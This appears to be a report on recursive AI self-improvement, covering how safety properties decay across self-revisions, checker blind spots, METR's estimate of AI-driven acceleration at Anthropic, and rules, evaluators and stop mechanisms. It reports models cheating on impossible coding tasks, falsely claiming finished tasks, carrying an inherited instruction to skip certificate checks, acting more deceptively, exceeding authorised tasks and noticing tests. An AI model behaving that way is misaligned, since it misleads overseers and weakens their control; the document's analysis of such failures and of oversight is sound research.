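Safety can also decline by accident. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which training on harmless data, or accumulating experience, made models less safe. They also cite a study in which the scores a system used to decide which changes to accept rose while its answers became less correct by an outside standard.

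In another experiment, a fault proved hard to remove. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system that can revise the instructions it uses to propose its next version (*Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?*, 2026). Some of its tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally reject, and the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean ones. The researchers had planted the certificate tasks deliberately, but programmers often use self-signed certificates when testing software, so the same thing could happen without an attacker.

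Behaviour improved in at least one experiment. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents produced code that ran fast in an isolated speed test but was little faster inside a real program. The first agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, one from the middle of the run in 39%, the last in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. The improvement is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but the last agent beat the engineers' agent by only three cases. The last agent was also hard to understand. The researchers couldn't tell which parts of its code mattered, and when they replayed one of its rules for choosing between solutions, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

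Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They monitored the agents and their code changes, but the main benchmarks measured only coding, so a gradual decline in safety might not have shown up in the scores.

### The arithmetic of inheritance

The earlier example of 100 versions, each with a 1% risk, also applies to a safety property such as always reporting failed tests. If each revision has a 99% chance of preserving the property, the chance that it survives all 100 is about 37%. If a check after each revision catches and repairs 90% of the losses, the risk of a lasting loss falls to 0.1% per revision, and the chance that the property survives all 100 rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

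This assumes that the checker misses failures at random, whereas a checker built on the same model as the system may share its blind spots. Let $q$ be the chance that a revision breaks the property, $b$ the share of failures in a shared blind spot, and $m$ the chance of missing any other failure. The chance of getting through $n$ revisions without lasting damage is

$$\bigl(1-q\,[\,b+(1-b)\,m\,]\bigr)^{n}.$$

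For 100 revisions with $q = 0.01$, and checkers that each catch 90% of the failures outside the blind spot, this gives:

| Share of failures in the blind spot | One checker | Two checkers of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If half of all failures are in the blind spot, a second checker of the same kind adds almost nothing. A much weaker checker with different blind spots, such as another company's model or a person, would help more. If it caught only half of all failures, but independently of the first checker, it would raise the chance from 0.58 to 0.76.

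The table treats every missed failure as permanent. If the checker re-examines the whole system at each revision, it will probably catch a random miss one revision later. With no blind spot, the chance that the property holds after revision 100 is then about 0.999, although there is still a 10% chance that a failure got past a check at some point. The first number matters more for a reversible fault, and the second for harm that later checks can't undo, such as a stolen copy of the model. Failures in the blind spot remain however many times the checker runs. If they are 20% of all failures, the chance that the property holds after revision 100 is only about 0.82.

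All these probabilities are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured them for a real system, and they would probably change as the system did.

### Handing safety research to AI

If AI speeds up its own development, it could also speed up the research that makes it safe, and there is some evidence that it can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known kinds of misbehaviour and compares the AI researchers with 28 human ones. But benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten, and according to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

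Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the difference matters a great deal. They work at AISI, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under a common plan, each generation of AI agents helps people to judge whether the next one is safe to deploy.
2. This requires judgements that are hard to check, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty says about a model in real use.
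3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.
4. Agents that share weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so a large pile of evidence may be worth much less than it seems.
5. In most fields, later experience exposes errors. A mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
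6. The plan could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

The fourth step can make a large difference. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and the studies worthless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, and adding more studies that rely on the same assumption can't bring it any lower than that.

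Human scientists share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in because they thought light needed something to travel through. So the case against automation depends on AI's errors being harder to find than human ones, which is plausible but not yet well measured. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task 29% of the time. They accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they worry more about agents that invent the safety measures as well as the methods, because a flawed measure would affect all the research that relies on it.

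They see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on questions with known answers and hope that good judgement carries over to harder ones, or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts for people to check. The first can fail without anyone noticing, and for the second, nobody has a good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are related. The argument is much weaker for work that a program can check, such as a proof that an agent can't edit its own log. Companies therefore have a reason to make as much of their safety case as possible checkable by a program, but they probably can't do this for the most important judgement, which is whether a new model's good behaviour will last.

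### From small loops to frontier models

In most of these experiments the underlying model never changes. Better tools can help a model only so much, which may be why some runs level off. A company can raise that limit by training a new model, so a plateau in AIDE² is weak evidence about whether progress at Anthropic or OpenAI will slow down. The experiments also use tasks that a program can score, and their budgets are tiny compared with those companies' budgets. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their work.

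Failures in small loops are more informative. If an agent with a fixed model can overfit its tests or pass on a bad instruction within a few dozen revisions, a larger system could do the same unless its builders have better safeguards. The larger system also has more to revise, and people will find it harder to read all the changes.

A short run with no observed safety loss is weak evidence that repeated revision is safe. If each accepted revision had a 1% chance of destroying a safety property, a run with seven accepted revisions, like that of AIDE², would have a 93% chance of showing no loss. Researchers would need about 300 accepted revisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, and they would have to test for the right property throughout. By comparison, the longest run of the Darwin Gödel Machine lasted 150 rounds.

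## Measuring how far AI is speeding up its own development

The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to the research. If the factor is 2, a company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Nobody can observe the factor directly, because that would require rerunning the past year without AI. Companies and outside evaluators estimate it from things they can count, or ask researchers how much AI helps them. Estimates for Anthropic in 2026 range from 1.1 to 12, largely because people are measuring different things.

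### Code, experiments and agents

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. But writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI does it instantly, the researcher gets at most 1.7 times as much done, because everything else takes as long as before. The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, because it can't pass 100% however much the AI improves.

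The amount of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic's engineers now produce about eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In a simple model where research output grows with the cube root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much code doubles output. If half of today's code is padding, output grows by a factor of only 1.6.

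AI's share of research work seems closer to what people want to know. Anthropic puts the share that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision at 26%. But this share can rise even if people work just as they did before. If a team still runs its usual 100 experiments a month and its agents run another 35 on their own, AI's share is 26%. The extra experiments might include a breakthrough, or they might be ones that nobody had thought worth the trouble. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher described something similar to METR, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

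The number of hours agents work per researcher, or of tokens they produce, is an even less reliable measure of progress. By this measure, the agents that flooded a shared computer with requests would have looked extremely productive, though nearly all the requests were rejected. These counts are more useful for measuring oversight. If agent work per researcher grows tenfold and review time stays the same, the share of the work that people can check falls by 90%.

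A fixed test of research skill avoids some of these problems. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models have clearly become much better at this kind of work, but that doesn't mean Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have probably already made the most obvious improvements to the code they actually use.

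### What researchers say about themselves

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is working much faster, but may have needed only one chart. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

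People may overestimate how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. The LessWrong commenter wunan cites that study as a reason to distrust the gains that Anthropic's staff report. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about today's models, but people still have difficulty judging their own speed.

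METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and a larger group. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the remaining sample made it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Comparing work done with and without AI is the best way to measure its effect, but the experiment gets harder to run as people come to depend on AI.

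Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large productivity gains from AI. Early in 2026, the median heavy user reported a twofold gain. A later claim of a fourfold gain prompted Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic could do equally well without AI if its technical staff fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The post considers this equivalence very unlikely. By October, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

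Even if that were accurate, Anthropic's models wouldn't be improving 12 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software accounts for a share $s$ of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve $(1+s)/s$ times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times if $s$ is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.
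2. Better software requires both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need to be about 10 times as fast.

Cotra points out that this is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls. But the second step depends heavily on how much researchers matter compared with computers. In a model of this kind, a threefold speed-up in software requires researchers to be 39 times as fast if the exponent on their labour is 0.3, 9 times if it is 0.5, and 5 times if it is 0.7. Because the answer varies so much with the exponent, the match could easily be a coincidence. The calculation does show that a company can make its researchers several times faster and only double its rate of progress.

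### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures what models can do, not how fast their developers work. METR finds how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Had it doubled every 7 months, as METR earlier estimated, it would have reached only about 7 hours.

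A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that people can leave it alone for that long. If failures came at a constant rate, it would manage 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR also based the figure on tasks whose answers it can check, whereas much of research consists of deciding which question to ask. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to test them, and has to find out how long skilled people take on each one.

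A longer horizon makes faster research possible, but it isn't evidence that a company's research has sped up. The company might lack the computers to run enough copies of the model, or its staff might spend the time they save on checking the results.

Another approach is to compare how fast a broad index of capabilities rose before and after AI began to help. This comes closest to measuring the acceleration factor, but it has to account for computing power, since a company that suddenly trains a much larger model will get a higher score even if its research is no faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Mythos Preview, which seems to belong to a larger class of models than Claude Opus. If extra computing power caused the jump, progress might slow afterwards. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would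 inflate their scores on its own version of the index.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to address these problems by combining an index with evidence from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power used in training and other training metrics, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

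Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main numbers behind this:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 |
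| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are, which matter just as much. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

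Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer, unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change in the rate afterward. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. That would mean AI progress has accelerated, but by less than the headline figure.

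Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the largest. METR guesses that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Most of AI's contribution seems to come from helping people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although staff described early signs that it might soon.

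As Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and said the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

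The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor, but outsiders also need this information most. Anyone can redraw the index graph, as dprkay did within days, but outsiders cannot check the 80% because METR's reasons for it are redacted. The public has to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access by criticising redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

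### When 2 is the limit

Anthropic has made the acceleration factor a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. The policy has a category for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

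METR had already criticised the evidence Anthropic used to judge such risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought the report didn't adequately support the conclusion. It said that a staff survey was too small and poorly framed, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it.

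The August report came much closer to the limit. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, because the models' scores on its most concrete tests were getting too close to the maximum to show further improvement. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

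| 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Late September | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing to sell shares | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About 2, with wide uncertainty |
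| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold has already been crossed |

In Cotra's view, the speedup crossed the threshold sometime within a three-month period, but nobody can identify the exact day. This is partly because of random error. Reasonable analyses of the same index put the speedup factor anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

People can also accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree, because the policy requires judgements about baseline, scope and cause. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was rather slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The index has lately risen by about 29 points a year, and dividing this by 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15. If the fastest sustained rate was 18, the factor is only 1.6. METR's estimate also covers well-specified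 tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall. Finally, a strict reader could say that AI's own contribution is only a factor of 1.8, but Cotra's reading requires only a doubling that AI plausibly caused.

Cotra has the stronger case on the wording, because the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

A change of pace also takes time to detect. If an index that had been rising by 15 points a year began to rise by 30, the gap between new models and the old trend would grow by 1.25 points a month. If individual models often land 3 points above or below the trend, a convincing gap of 6 points would take nearly five months to appear. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in nearly ten months. METR dates the faster trend from October 2025 and published its assessment 13 months later. A company that wanted an earlier warning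 could treat the threshold as crossed once it could no longer rule out a factor of 2, but it would get more false alarms.

### What governments can see

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November 2026. The next day, the British prime minister cited an AISI finding that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026). By AISI's strict definition, RSI hasn't arrived, so the finding presumably concerns the automation of research that might lead to it. A government that used "RSI" and "research automation" interchangeably could announce either that RSI had begun or that it hadn't, based on the same evidence.

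AISI also discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track, and warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of what such evidence might include. Scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use those models both changed the estimate. A government that watched only public releases would have seen neither the scores nor the dates. It would also need the estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic removed.

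Toner and colleagues also set out to identify new evidence that could show how far automation will go. Their distinction between engineers' and scientists' tasks suggests tracking whether AI has begun to choose experiments, which a count of lines of code would not show. As long as people choose the experiments, the time they need to choose well will limit the pace of development, even if AI writes ever more of the code. That limit will begin to disappear if AI starts choosing experiments and its choices turn out as well as people's.

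### Forecasting the pace

Overall progress might be predictable even if nobody can predict what a particular model will do, just as a room's temperature is predictable when the motion of its molecules isn't. An index that combines many benchmarks averages out a lot of surprises, and time horizons have followed a fairly steady exponential curve for long periods. But the curve has become steeper. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 11-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold, so a forecast that correctly assumed exponential growth could still be off by a factor of nine.

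*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth at about 10-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could no longer raise that share as quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Some forecasts of the acceleration look too low beside METR's estimate. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Cotra thinks that METR's result, taken at face value, points to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. If most forecasters err in the same direction,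 averaging their forecasts doesn't help much. They could all raise their estimates, but that would be a mistake if a shortage of chips or ideas then slowed progress.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd shows this with revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose. That effect will fade once Anthropic dominates the total, and a forecast that extended the rising growth rates would be far too high.

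So it has been easier to predict that AI would keep improving than how fast. This weakens the part of Anthropic's threshold that relies on the company's own forecasts, which should give the earliest warning. If its forecasters also underestimate the pace, they will predict a doubling only after it has begun.

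## Rules, outside checks and the power to stop

Governing self-improvement takes more than knowing, for example, that AI has doubled a company's pace. It also requires a trigger, such as a threshold, and someone with enough access to see when a company has reached it. Someone must then decide what the company has to do and be able to enforce that decision, and others must be able to check that the company complied. At present, AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, judge whether they have reached them and decide what to do next.

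According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. Conitzer's working group filled a spreadsheet with conditions for going ahead, ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. One person had declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

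### What companies promise to do

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model rates "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It rates "Critical" if it can do AI research entirely by itself, or if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft to a set standard, and a Critical rating requires it to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

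In 2026 OpenAI gave a model a High rating in this category for the first time. Under the 2025 text, that mainly means tighter security. This makes a capable research assistant harder to steal, but OpenAI's staff can still use it to build the next model, so self-improvement continues as fast as before.

A group of OpenAI staff recommends what to do about a risky model, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. In August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Path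 to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September, and the company released the model with stronger safeguards. Cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI has reached its top rating, and the company might well respond the same way if a model reached that rating for self-improvement.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required security that could resist government-backed thieves, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company had also pledged not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now relies more on published risk reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety review before large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. This addresses self-improvement more directly,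 because self-improvement happens inside the company, often months before any release.

All three companies judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, and they can rewrite the policy afterwards.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance treats loss of control as one of these risks, and lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities to consider. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If an American company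 uses a model only to build its successor, the Act may not apply until the company sells something in Europe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe from using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete would grow by nearly 80% in that time. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 11 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

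As amended, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, classes both laws and a 2026 Illinois law as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three, but he now thinks frontier models need binding technical tests, as aircraft do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice passed.

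In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down completely. The governor vetoed it. Under the bill, developers would still have decided, in most cases, when to shut a model down. In a commentary published by LawAI, a defender of SB 1047 and RAISE accepts that they involve trade-offs. Both bar private lawsuits and cap penalties at a level unlikely to ruin a company, which answers some critics but weakens the deterrent.

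Company law may add some pressure. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors of companies that use RSI already risk liability under Delaware law, which requires boards to oversee serious risks. But directors answer to shareholders, who can sue only after something has gone wrong. None of these laws limits how fast AI may improve AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

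Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

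These evaluators might notice a rising acceleration factor months before it shows in a public release, and they may also hear from worried staff. But a bank examiner works for a public authority that can give the bank orders, while METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission. The evaluators can inspect and publish, but the company still decides whether to stop. Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from its November report.

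The companies have disagreed about whether that should change. A June commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined their proposals for federal rules. OpenAI's plan would not let an evaluator block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the mandatory tests to cover automated AI research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

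### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

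This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product because of a test result. The testers had full access, and OpenAI enforced its own decision. But that decision was about release, and a rule about self-improvement would also have to cover whether staff could use such a model to write code or produce training data for its replacement. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision probably meant a delay of weeks.

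Stopping one release can also make it less informative when a later model passes the same test. Suppose a model with a hidden flaw has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests three such models and releases the first to pass, it has about a 49% chance of releasing a flawed model. Retesting is reasonable if the developers have fixed the cause of the failure, but they need evidence of the fix besides the new score. Another reason to want such evidence is OpenAI's finding, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

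### A wait between generations

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law that would take several of these decisions away from companies. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow it down. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) summarises the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

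- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching progress in safety and security.

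Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. During those 14 days, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 extra staff to safety-related work. These steps came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

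A waiting period before each new model can be used in research limits how many generations can be built in a year. If every model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. That limit would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, but it matters much less now because the older model stays in use during the wait. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait delays progress by between two and three days, and a 90-day wait by about 15.

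The rules would also need to define carefully what counts as a new model. A company could make ten improvements of 5% each, all too small to be considered significant, and end up with a system 63% better. Or it could leave the model alone and let agents rewrite the code around it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. A rule that applied only when a company finished training a model would not cover those code changes. A better rule would depend on how much the whole system had improved since the last review, which someone would have to measure.

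Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also thinks federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, complying with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but is unhappy with the strategy behind the essay. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages them to race, and that a company in second place can set a good example too.

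### A person at every generation

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more detailed about who decides what. Ginns and colleagues think a moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major country agreed to it and others could verify compliance. They do not expect such an agreement, so they describe how a company could automate research with people still in control.

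Before each project, human researchers would sort the AI's expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model is trained or tested, would need a written case and human approval. An AI monitor from another company would also have to approve all non-routine work, and it would report to a panel independent of the developer. The panel would answer to a new government body and could contact it directly without asking the company's board.

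Any of the monitors could freeze the work, but only a person on the outside panel could restart it. This is probably the best idea in the proposal, because at present a manager under deadline pressure can restart a paused job, and under this rule nobody in the company could. Who controls the switch is a bigger difficulty than how fast it works. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system at OpenAI that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but OpenAI staff still decide when to give that instruction and when to let the work continue.

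| Decision | Companies' own policies | Amodei's plan | Ginns and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work too risky? | The company | The company, then government or licensed testers | Researchers set tiers, and outsiders check |
| Who can stop it? | The company | The government can too | Any monitor |
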